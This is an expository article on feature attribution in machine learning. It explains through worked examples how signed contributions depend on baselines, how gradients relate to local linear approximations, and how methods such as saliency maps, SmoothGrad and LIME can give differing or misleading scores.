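# Signed feature contributions as blame for a prediction, and their reading as local linear approximations

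## What a signed contribution means in a linear model

Feature attribution is an area of machine learning research that deals with single predictions. Here, a *model* is a function that takes a list of numbers, the *features*, and returns one number, the *prediction*. A feature might be a person's income, the brightness of a pixel, or the presence of some chemical group. An attribution method takes one input and its prediction and gives each feature a signed number, the *attribution score*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe these scores as distributing "credit (or blame)" for the prediction among the features, and most users read them that way, taking a large negative score to mean that the feature lowered the prediction.

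Researchers built these methods for neural networks and other models too complicated to read directly. A linear model can be understood without these methods, so it is a good example for showing what the scores measure.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. Suppose a lender uses the rule

credit score = 50 + 0.4 × income − 6 × missed payments,

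with income in thousands a year. An applicant with an income of 60 and 3 missed payments scores 50 + 24 − 18 = 56. How much of that 56 is due to the missed payments?

One candidate answer is the *slope*, the partial derivative of the output with respect to one feature. It measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The list of all slopes is the *gradient*. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, here 0.4 and −6, which are the same for every applicant. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that an explanation made of weights alone would be identical for every input, so it cannot account for this applicant's particular score.

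To do that one needs a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people who blame a cause are implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For a model, the stand-in for "without it" is a *baseline*, a reference input (or set of inputs) with its own prediction. The *contribution* of a feature is its signed share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. In a linear model the share is

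contribution = weight × (feature value − baseline value).

The constant 50 appears in both predictions and cancels, so the contributions add up exactly to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called *completeness*.

One possible baseline is an applicant with an income of 50 and one missed payment, who scores 64. The applicant under review earns 10 more, which contributes 0.4 × 10 = +4 points, and has missed two more payments, which contributes −6 × 2 = −12. The contributions sum to −8, the difference between the applicant's score of 56 and the baseline's 64. Another possible baseline is someone with an income of 80 and four missed payments, who scores 58. Compared with this baseline, the same applicant earns 20 less, which contributes −8 points, and has missed one payment fewer, which contributes +6. Both signs have flipped, although the slopes are still 0.4 and −6. The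 table shows three more baselines for the same applicant.

| Baseline (income, missed payments) | Baseline score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1 | 64 | +4 | −12 | −8 |
| 80, 4 | 58 | −8 | +6 | −2 |
| 0, 0 | 50 | +24 | −18 | +6 |
| 70, 3 | 60 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 55, 2 | 60 | +2 | −6 | −4 |

With an all-zero baseline, the formula becomes *gradient times input*, each slope multiplied by the feature's own value. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug a linear model. Zero is a sensible reference for missed payments but a strange one for income. Another common baseline is the average of the data. With that baseline, the formula also gives the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect as one switches features from absent to present in every possible order. *True to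 the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) sets out this result for the version of the Shapley value that fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. The order of switching makes no difference here, because in a linear model a feature adds the same amount whichever others are already present.

In the last two rows, the lender approves applicants at 60 and the refused applicant wants to know what accounts for the missing 4 points. Both baselines score exactly 60, so the contributions add up to the same shortfall, but the split between features depends on which baseline is used. With one, income accounts for the whole shortfall and missed payments for none of it. With the other, missed payments account for more than the whole shortfall and income makes a small positive contribution. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement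 Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same dependence on the baseline in a neural network trained on simulated data, where one feature had a weight of 1 and an average value of 2. That feature's contributions centred on 2 when measured from zero and on zero when measured from the average. Koenen and Wright treat the two results as answers to different questions, and in the linear case it is hard to read them any other way.

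### Sensitivity and share

A slope measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in the feature would change the output, while a contribution measures a share of a difference that already exists. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a slope has units of output per unit of feature, while a contribution has units of output. If the lender starts to record income in single dollars instead of thousands, the slope drops from 0.4 to 0.0004, but the contribution stays at +4 points. A ranking of features by the size of their slopes therefore depends partly on the units in which the features are recorded.

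The two rankings can disagree even when the units match. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years: 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Somebody with a spare dollar should clearly put it into the second. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first and only $10,000 from the second. (Ancona and colleagues call the slopes "local" attributions and the contributions "global" ones. Many other writers use "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so the word needs care.)

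In a linear model, the slope times any change in a feature gives the resulting change in output. The contribution, with its sign reversed, gives the change in output from resetting the feature to its baseline value. The −12 in the first row means that the applicant would score 12 points more with one missed payment instead of three. Chen and colleagues used this in an experiment with a linear model of loan default, fitted to data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one after another. Ranking by the values described above lowered the predicted log odds of default far more than ranking by a rival version that spreads credit over correlated features. This result is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because the features are ranked by how much resetting each one lowers the output.

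A contribution has the same sign as the slope when the feature is above its baseline and the opposite sign when it is below. The sign of a contribution therefore doesn't show whether raising or lowering the feature would improve the score. In the second row of the table, missed payments contribute +6, but missing another payment would still lower the applicant's score by 6 points, whatever the baseline. Similarly, income contributes −8, but earning less would lower the score further.

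How much the two numbers differ in practice depends on the data. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard toy model of chaotic weather, and compared several attribution methods at 500 points. Signed slopes and signed gradient-times-input scores were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35. The network's forecasts were excellent, so a bad model doesn't explain the low correlation. The low correlation also doesn't prove that the network is strongly nonlinear. Even in a perfectly linear model, multiplying a slope by a feature's difference from its reference would scramble the signs if the feature were above the reference about half the time and below it otherwise.

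### Blame without a cause

Credit and blame are fitting figures of speech for a feature's share of a result. Sundararajan and colleagues colloquially describe attribution as "assigning the blame (or credit)" for an output. The −12 means that the applicant missed two more payments than the person they are compared with, and that the rule deducts 6 points for each. It does not show whether the applicant was at fault, whether the deduction is fair, or whether a lender could lawfully cite it in a refusal. A positive contribution is not necessarily favorable either, since in a model that predicts the risk of default, it raises the predicted risk.

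Even in a linear model, a contribution does not establish anything about causes in the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with a target Y and an unrelated nuisance X₂. The model's inputs are X₂ and a contaminated measurement, X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the nuisance and recovers Y exactly. X₂ has a weight of 1, the same as X₁, and receives a contribution whenever it differs from its baseline, although X₂ alone gives no information about Y. The slope also misleads anyone who wants to act on it. The slope of 1 describes a change in X₂ with X₁ held fixed, but in this setting any intervention on X₂ changes X₁ by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the prediction does not change.

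Haufe and colleagues call such features suppressors and think they are common. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. If normal pressure rises with age, age gets a negative weight, and an elderly patient will see age listed with a negative contribution, which can be misread as age protecting against the disease.

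*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives a similar warning based on a simulation. It appears in the documentation of SHAP, the most widely known family of tools for estimating Shapley values. The authors simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a nonlinear model, built from decision trees, to predict who would renew. Customers who reported more bugs got higher contributions towards renewal from that feature, even though in the simulation reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and encountering one makes renewal less likely. The contributions were positive because customers who need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, and the model had no direct measure of need. Discounts showed a negative pattern in the contributions, although their simulated effect was small and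 positive. In both cases the contributions described the model correctly. A finance department can use such a model to forecast revenue, but a manager cannot rely on it to decide how to raise renewals.

### The tangent plane

Most models of interest are not linear, and their slopes change from one input to the next. Around any single input, though, a smooth model looks nearly flat. The *tangent plane* is the linear function that matches the model's value and its slopes at that input (with many features, strictly a hyperplane). If x is the input and d the list of changes to its features, then

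f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + slopes · d,

where the dot means: multiply each slope by the change in its feature and add up. For the credit rule the two sides are equal for every d, because the model is its own tangent plane. For other models there is an error, whose leading part is

½ dᵀHd.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes as each feature moves. The expression multiplies each entry in the table by the two feature changes it refers to, adds up the products and halves the sum. The error is small when the step is short or when the slopes hardly change in the direction of the step. It grows with the square of the step's length, so doubling the step makes the error about four times as large.

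Suppose the lender now subtracts the square of the number of missed payments instead of six times the number. The applicant with an income of 60 and 3 missed payments scores 50 + 24 − 9 = 65, and the slope for missed payments at that point is still −6. A fourth missed payment would lower the score by 7 points, while the tangent plane predicts a drop of 6. Going back to one missed payment would raise the score by 8 points, while the plane predicts a rise of 12. The second derivative is −2, so the formula gives errors of −1 and −4, which are exact because the function is quadratic.

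With that bend, the two readings of an attribution score no longer agree. Against the first baseline, an income of 50 and one missed payment, the new rule gives 69 and the gap to explain is −4. Income still contributes +4, which leaves −8 for missed payments. Multiplying the slope at the input by the distance from the baseline gives −12 instead, so the total misses the gap by 4 points. The slope at the baseline, −2, gives −4, and the total also misses by 4 points. Averaging the slopes on the way from baseline to input gives −4 per payment and hence the correct −8, which is the idea behind a method called Integrated Gradients. But the −8 does not show how much a fourth missed payment would lower the prediction.

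The equation "prediction = baseline prediction + sum of contributions" holds for a list of contributions at one input, but it doesn't predict the model's output at nearby inputs, even though its form can make the list look like a linear model. Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) write in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that, of the explanation methods they compare, only the plain gradient makes the whole model linear in its inputs, while the rest are linear in something else, such as the contributions themselves.

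Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their graphs consist of flat pieces joined at creases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes such a network as a collection of linear models, each valid in its own neighbourhood. Within one piece, the Hessian is zero and the tangent plane matches the network exactly. The slopes change abruptly at a crease, and the first and second derivatives at the original input don't indicate how near the crease is.

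## A classifier of mutagenic chemicals explained by its slopes

The tangent plane describes a model only near one input, but that may be enough for someone asking about one prediction. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) gave the first full statement of the idea that the slopes at an input can explain its prediction. Most tools at the time ranked features by how useful they were over a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues use a class of points that fills a triangle to show what such a ranking misses. Over the whole dataset both coordinates matter equally, but along two of the triangle's sides a single coordinate almost completely determines the class.

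For a classifier with two classes, let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to the positive class. The explanation of the prediction at an input x₀ is then

∇p(x₀), the gradient of p at x₀,

with one slope for each feature. The sign shows whether the probability would rise or fall if the feature increased a little, and the absolute value shows how strongly. Taken together, the slopes give the direction in which the probability rises fastest.

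For more than two classes, the definition uses the probability that the input does *not* belong to its predicted class. A positive score then means that raising the feature would make the predicted class less probable. When a two-class model puts an input in the positive class, the two definitions give the same numbers with opposite signs, so a reader has to know which definition was used before interpreting a positive score as support for the prediction.

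Neither definition has a baseline, so the scores measure sensitivity and do not divide the prediction among the features. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is harmful, a molecule with no nitro group can have a large positive slope for nitro groups, because adding one would raise the predicted risk. Blaming the molecule's present risk on a group it lacks would be odd.

### Toxic groups and steroids

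The paper's main experiment predicts whether a chemical is mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations in DNA. Drug developers want to avoid such chemicals. Baehrens and colleagues had results for 6,512 compounds from the Ames test, the standard laboratory test for mutagenicity. They described each compound by 142 counts of molecular substructures, trained a model on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and kept the other 4,512 for testing. The model was a Gaussian process classifier, which estimates the probability that a new compound is mutagenic from its similarity to the training compounds. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen mutagenic compound gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

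They then computed all 142 slopes at every test compound. The training data contained no information about which substructures chemists consider dangerous, so they could check the slopes against a published list of such groups. Nine of the ten listed toxic groups had positive slopes, and their mean rank was 19 when all 142 features were ordered from highest mean slope to lowest. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, and very few compounds in the dataset contain it. Five groups that make certain toxic groups harmless had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have if they filled the last five places. The results held on ten other random splits of the data.

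This is good evidence that the signs of the slopes, averaged over thousands of compounds, reflect real chemistry that the model had learned. Baehrens and colleagues also conclude that chemists could have discovered the toxic groups from the slopes alone, which seems a little generous. The nine groups had a mean rank of 19, but a perfect ordering would have given them a mean rank of 5. Other substructures were therefore mixed in with them, and a chemist without the list would have needed another way to tell which were toxic.

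They also state that adding a toxic group to a test compound will raise its predicted probability of being mutagenic. A slope supports this only for small changes, but a chemist has to add a whole group. This is often a large change in the model's input, because the model used standardized counts. If one compound in fifty contains a certain group once, the standard deviation of that count is 0.14, and adding the group moves the feature by about seven standard deviations. The slopes at the original compound don't show whether the tangent plane is still accurate that far away.

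Epoxides, small rings that contain an oxygen atom, are among the nine toxic groups, but the ranking does not hold for them in steroids. The slope for epoxides was just below zero in almost all steroids that contain one, and positive in almost all other compounds that do. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, and the model had learned this from the test results. The ranking would have misled anyone developing a steroid drug, because the many other compounds outweigh the steroids in it. A linear model could not have represented the exception, because it has a single slope for epoxides.

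The slopes for a second toxic group, aliphatic nitrosamine, were also smaller in steroids, an effect that Baehrens and colleagues had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature. The evidence here is weaker because of how the model calculates p. It first computes an unbounded score and then turns it into a probability with an S-shaped curve, so every slope of p contains a factor for the steepness of that curve. The factor is 0.40 at p = 0.5 but 0.027 at p = 0.99 or 0.01, so a feature's slope can be fifteen times smaller just because the prediction is more confident. Small nitrosamine slopes could mean that the group matters less in steroids, or that the predictions for those steroids were more confident. The factor is always positive, so it cannot explain why the epoxide slopes fell below zero.

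### Stepping along the slope

If slopes show how to change an input, we can test them by making the change. Baehrens and colleagues did this with handwritten twos and eights, small images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained a support vector machine on 100 digits, and it misclassified 5% of the test digits. A support vector machine returns a decision score rather than a probability, so they built an imitation that estimates the probability of "two" at any point from the labels the machine gives to the training digits, with nearby digits counting more. They took the slopes from this imitation, which disagreed with the original on only 2% of the test digits.

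Each digit was changed in equal steps in the direction that its slopes gave for the other class, and the slopes were not recalculated along the way. Some twos turned into eights as the missing strokes filled in. The edits were sensible even for a dash that was in the dataset by mistake, labelled as a two. But some eights never became twos. For digits outside the training set, the slopes were less pronounced, and several twos also failed to become eights.

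If the tangent plane were accurate everywhere, no digit could get stuck, given enough steps. A plane that is not level keeps rising in its steepest direction, so its predicted probability must eventually pass one half. For the digits that got stuck, either the slopes changed along the way or the border was farther off than the steps went. Baehrens and colleagues suspect that some of the stuck eights lay deep inside the cloud of eights. The experiment is informal, since they report the outcome in pictures and give no success rate, but it is an early direct test of how far from an input a local linear reading stays accurate.

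### Wrong directions and zero slopes

The imitation was necessary for another reason too. In the support vector machines that Baehrens and colleagues discuss, training points add positive or negative bumps to the decision score, and far from all the data the bumps die away and the score returns towards zero. Suppose there is one feature, with the positive class around 2 and the negative class around −2, and the score is

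f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²) − exp(−(x + 2)²).

At x = −1 the slope is +0.74, which correctly indicates that the positive class lies to the right. At x = −3, on the far side of the negative class, the slope is −0.74. Moving left from there does raise the score, from a negative value back toward zero, but it leads away from both classes, so the slope gives the wrong direction to the positive class.

Gaussian process classifiers have a milder form of the same problem, because their predicted probability returns to 0.5 far from the training data. Baehrens and colleagues reply that the misleading slopes are too small to matter when looking for the most influential features. This is true when comparing slopes between inputs, but it doesn't help a user who ranks the features of a single remote input, where all the slopes are small.

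The imitation avoids the wrong directions if its width, which sets how far away a training point still counts, is well chosen. A narrow width makes the slopes zero throughout the interior of a class, and a width that is too large makes some of them point the wrong way again. Because the imitation uses only the labels, two classifiers that agree on every label get the same explanation, however much their scores differ.

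A different failure occurs when a class lies between two others. Baehrens and colleagues also explained a classifier that separates one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*, which the model treats as a single class. *Setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones, so the slopes for petal size have opposite signs in those two species and must pass through zero somewhere between them.

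In a one-feature model of this case, let the probability of the middle class be p(x) = exp(−x²), whose slope is −2x·exp(−x²). The last column of the table gives the feature's contribution relative to a baseline of x = 2, where the probability is 0.02.

| x | Probability | Slope | Contribution against x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.78 | +0.78 | +0.76 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.78 | +0.76 |

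At x = 0 the model is certain, and x is its only feature, yet the slope is zero. A user who reads slopes as credit would conclude that the feature had nothing to do with the prediction. At x = 0.5 the slope and the contribution correctly have opposite signs. The slope is negative because moving farther right would lower the probability, while the contribution is positive because 0.5 is much closer to the centre of the class than 2 is. The tangent at x = 0.5 is also inaccurate a short distance away, since it gives a probability of 1.17 at x = 0.

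Baehrens and colleagues suggest using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, when the slope is zero. Its main eigenvector gives the direction in which the function bends most. If the model has a second feature that plays no role, the Hessian at the centre contains −2 for the first feature and zeros elsewhere, so the main eigenvector lies along the first feature's axis. This identifies the relevant feature but gives it no sign, because the eigenvector can equally well point left or right. The lack of a sign is correct here, since a step in either direction lowers the probability. For the same reason, no signed score based on the model's behaviour right at the peak can explain why the prediction is high. Where the probability is completely flat around the input, as in saturation, the second derivatives are also zero, so the Hessian can't identify the relevant feature.

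### Saliency maps and the missing sign

Slopes became a common way to explain image classifiers after Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied them, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, to a neural network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They approximated the network's score for a class by its tangent plane at the image, which gave a slope for every pixel. They then dropped the sign, kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels, and displayed the result as a *saliency map*. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change would affect the score most. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar earlier technique.

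Simonyan and colleagues wanted partly to locate objects in images, and the sign of a slope is of little use for that. In a public contest, a procedure based on their maps located objects with an error of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but the network behind the maps was never trained on object positions. The maps are less suited to assigning credit. Simonyan and colleagues justify them with a linear model, where they treat the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. But a pixel with a large weight contributes nothing if its value equals its baseline.

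Dropping the sign makes sense for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, although both are balls. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for varied photographs. In the dataset of handwritten digits they used, the digits are always white, so a positive slope indicates support for the class.

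Taking absolute values, however, removes the signs of the slopes. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of attribution methods because such maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Slopes without signs also no longer define a tangent plane, so one cannot use them to predict the effect of a change. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026), explanations of image classifiers that used absolute slopes could not distinguish between classes. Keeping all the signs did not work well there either, and many methods of that kind keep only the positive values.

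Absolute values can also hide whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomized. Much of that outline comes from multiplying by the image. Plain slopes, which aren't multiplied by the image, did change with the weights.

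Even if we keep a slope's sign, we still have to decide what it means. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) lists several incompatible interpretations of negative slopes in images, including that they mark regions belonging to a competing class and that they form around the important features. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of models that find blood vessels in medical scans, treats a positive slope as evidence that the voxel (a 3D pixel) pushes the prediction towards "vessel". But a positive slope only means that a brighter voxel would raise the score, and a voxel darker than its baseline can still have a negative contribution.

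## LIME: fitting a linear model around one prediction

A slope describes a model at a single point, and where the model is very confident, its slopes are often close to zero. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave this as one reason the slopes used by Baehrens and colleagues are hard to interpret. The paper's alternative, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many larger changes to the input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. This linear model is a *local surrogate*, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models whose slopes are zero almost everywhere, such as decision trees.

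Suppose a classifier has judged a film review to be positive. LIME first replaces the classifier's own inputs with features that a person can read. For text, these are the distinct words of the review, each either present (1) or absent (0). For photographs, they are *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME either leaves alone or greys out. It then makes thousands of copies of the input, switches off a random set of features in each, and runs the model on all of them. Each copy gets the weight

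exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is its distance from the original and σ is the *neighbourhood width*. Copies that have lost only a few words therefore count for more. LIME then picks a small number of features that together predict the model's outputs well. On these it fits a linear model by weighted least squares, which means that it chooses the coefficients with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors.

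Suppose the review contains the words "excellent" and "plot", and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "plot" the probability is 0.8, without "excellent" it is 0.3, and with neither it is 0.2. The fitted coefficients are +0.6 for "excellent" and +0.1 for "plot", with a constant of 0.2. Deleting "excellent" lowers the probability by 0.6, so its coefficient is its contribution relative to the same text without the word. The coefficients don't measure the effect of adding words that the review lacks, because LIME only deletes words.

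The linear model fits this example exactly, so the weights make no difference. Usually the effect of deleting a word depends on which other words remain, so its coefficient is a compromise over all the copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on review classifiers that used at most ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. Explanations based on slopes, computed by the method of Baehrens and colleagues, included far fewer. The test checked only which words LIME listed, so it provides no evidence about the signs or sizes of the coefficients.

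### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known experiment with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and disagreements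 were settled by majority.

Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so we don't know how much a second look alone would have changed the students' answers. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier either, so we don't know whether they would also have reduced trust in a classifier that deserved it. The students also only had to notice which patches stood out, not interpret the size of a coefficient.

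In a second experiment, crowd workers compared explanations of two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into atheist and Christian ones. The first was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheist group. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. The second classifier, trained after many such words were removed, did worse on the original posts but reached 69.0% on the websites. Most workers chose the second as the better one. They also did well with explanations from a simpler method, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, but better with LIME's.

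### One input, two signs

The surrogate's plane need not be the tangent plane. Take a model with one feature,

f(x) = x³ − x,

at the input x = 0, where the slope is −1. Draw samples from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and fit a straight line to the model's outputs. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x:

(E[x⁴] − E[x²]) / E[x²] = (3s⁴ − s²) / s² = 3s² − 1.

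The last column of the table shows how much of the variance in the outputs the fitted line explains.

| Width s | Fitted slope | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 92% |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | +2 | 40% |
| 2 | +11 | 56% |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but the sign of the score changes at s ≈ 0.58. With s = 1, about 68% of the samples lie between −1 and 1, where f(x) and x have opposite signs. These samples lower the slope, but the other 32% outweigh them because the cubic term makes the outputs so large farther from zero.

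The slope of +2 is correct as an average trend over the samples, but it can be badly wrong for a particular change. Moving from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, whereas the fitted line predicts a rise of 1. Moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6, whereas the fitted line predicts a rise of 4 and the tangent a fall of 2. Whether a user should increase x therefore depends on the size of the increase, which the score alone doesn't include.

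Averaging slopes gives the same result. SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues) adds random noise to the input many times and averages the slopes at the noisy copies, which makes saliency maps look cleaner. For the cubic, the slope at x is 3x² − 1, and its average over the Gaussian samples is again 3s² − 1. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME agree in expectation. This version of LIME draws its samples from a Gaussian around the input and drops the weights and the selection of features. Both methods then give each feature an expected score equal to its covariance with the model's output, divided by s². SmoothGrad's averages are therefore better understood as the slopes of a fitted plane than as a cleaner measurement of the tangent plane.

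Agarwal and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the model's gradient is never longer than G, then moving the input by a distance r changes the list of expected scores by at most G·r/(2s). This guarantee weakens as the neighbourhood narrows. Widening the neighbourhood makes explanations of similar inputs more alike, but it can also move the surrogate away from the tangent plane. There is no mathematical basis for deciding which of these properties a user should prefer.

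### What LIME returns for a linear model

LIME generally does not return the weights of a linear model, even though such a model is its own tangent plane. For numerical features such as income, the standard software divides the range into four bins, each with a quarter of the data. The surrogate's feature is whether a sample falls into the same bin as the input.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients of a slightly simplified version of this procedure. With many samples, their formula for a linear model amounts to

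coefficient = slope × (average of the feature inside the input's bin − average outside it),

where samples near the input count more in both averages. Each coefficient is thus proportional to the slope, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero, up to sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg count this as good news, since LIME does find the features that matter.

But the factor in brackets differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further unused features, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, although their slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero because the averages inside and outside the bin were equal. At still smaller widths, the formula gives x₂ a positive coefficient, although its slope is −10 everywhere. Curvature cannot explain these discrepancies because the model is linear.

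Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then analysed the standard software almost exactly as users run it. The software weights each sample only by how many of its features fall outside the input's bins. For linear models, LIME's coefficients then depend on the number of bins but not on the kernel width. In one experiment, with data spread evenly between −10 and 10 on ten features, four bins per feature produced clear coefficients, but five bins brought all ten close to zero. The input lay near the middle of the range, so with an odd number of bins it fell in the middle one, whose average equals the average across the others.

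For nonlinear models, the width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a model on wine data and found a coefficient that changed sign as they varied the width. They also showed that any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's slopes at them are quite different.

LIME is less local than its name suggests. At the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, a sample that misses the input's bin on every feature still has about half the weight of one that matches on all of them. A feature's coefficient is therefore close to a comparison between samples in the input's bin and samples anywhere else in the range of the data. This makes it a contribution against a very broad baseline, and a poor guide to the effect of small changes.

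LIME's scores for text and images do not involve bins and are easier to interpret. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, studied linear models that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. For a large width, the coefficient is approximately

1.36 × the word's weight × its TF-IDF value.

The factor is above 1 because the representation scales up the remaining words when others disappear. Apart from this factor, the score is the weight times the value, as in gradient times input. For more complicated text models, the sign of a coefficient can again depend on the width. In one example, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. At the default width of 0.25, a copy with half its words deleted still has half the weight of the full text in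 the fit.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that a linear model gives each superpixel the coefficient

sum over its pixels of weight × (pixel value − replacement value),

whatever the width. This is the same formula as for the contributions in the credit rule, with the replacement colour as the baseline. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its own average colour. A patch of even colour therefore changes very little when LIME switches it off, and its score can be close to zero even if the model relies on it.

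Garreau and Mardaoui also tested how far the linear result carries over to neural networks. They compared LIME's five highest-scoring superpixels with the five that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, measuring overlap as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, trained on small images. It fell to 0.71 for a network with 12 layers, and to 0.35 for a much larger network on ordinary photographs. Random choice would give about 0.05, so the methods still agreed more than they would by chance, but for the largest network they often highlighted different superpixels.

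### Why methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods fit a linear model to the original model. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the altered copies of the input they use) and their loss (the kind of error they minimise). Some match the original model's outputs at the copies, and others match its slopes. The last column shows what each method returns when the original model is itself linear and the baseline is zero.

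| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the fit matches | Score for a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise of vanishing width | slopes | weight |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes | weight |
| Continuous LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs | weight |
| Gradient times input | input scaled down by a vanishing amount | slopes | weight × value |
| Integrated Gradients | input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | slopes | weight × value |
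| LIME | random features switched off | outputs | weight × value |
| Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values | random features switched off, with different weights | outputs | weight × value |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | outputs | weight × value |

The row for LIME omits the bins that the standard software uses. Han and colleagues do not consider a surrogate with yes-or-no features a true approximation of a model with continuous inputs.

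They also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all possible inputs. Even if a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. No linear model keeps its error below d everywhere, so the explanation's error must reach d at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that contains that input.

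For the cubic, the tangent line −x is off by at most 0.001 between −0.1 and 0.1, but by 8 at x = 2. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fits badly may be far from any change a user cares about. For a linear model, d is zero and the theorem is trivial. Still, the theorem shows that looking for the best explanation makes sense only after specifying which changes it should cover.

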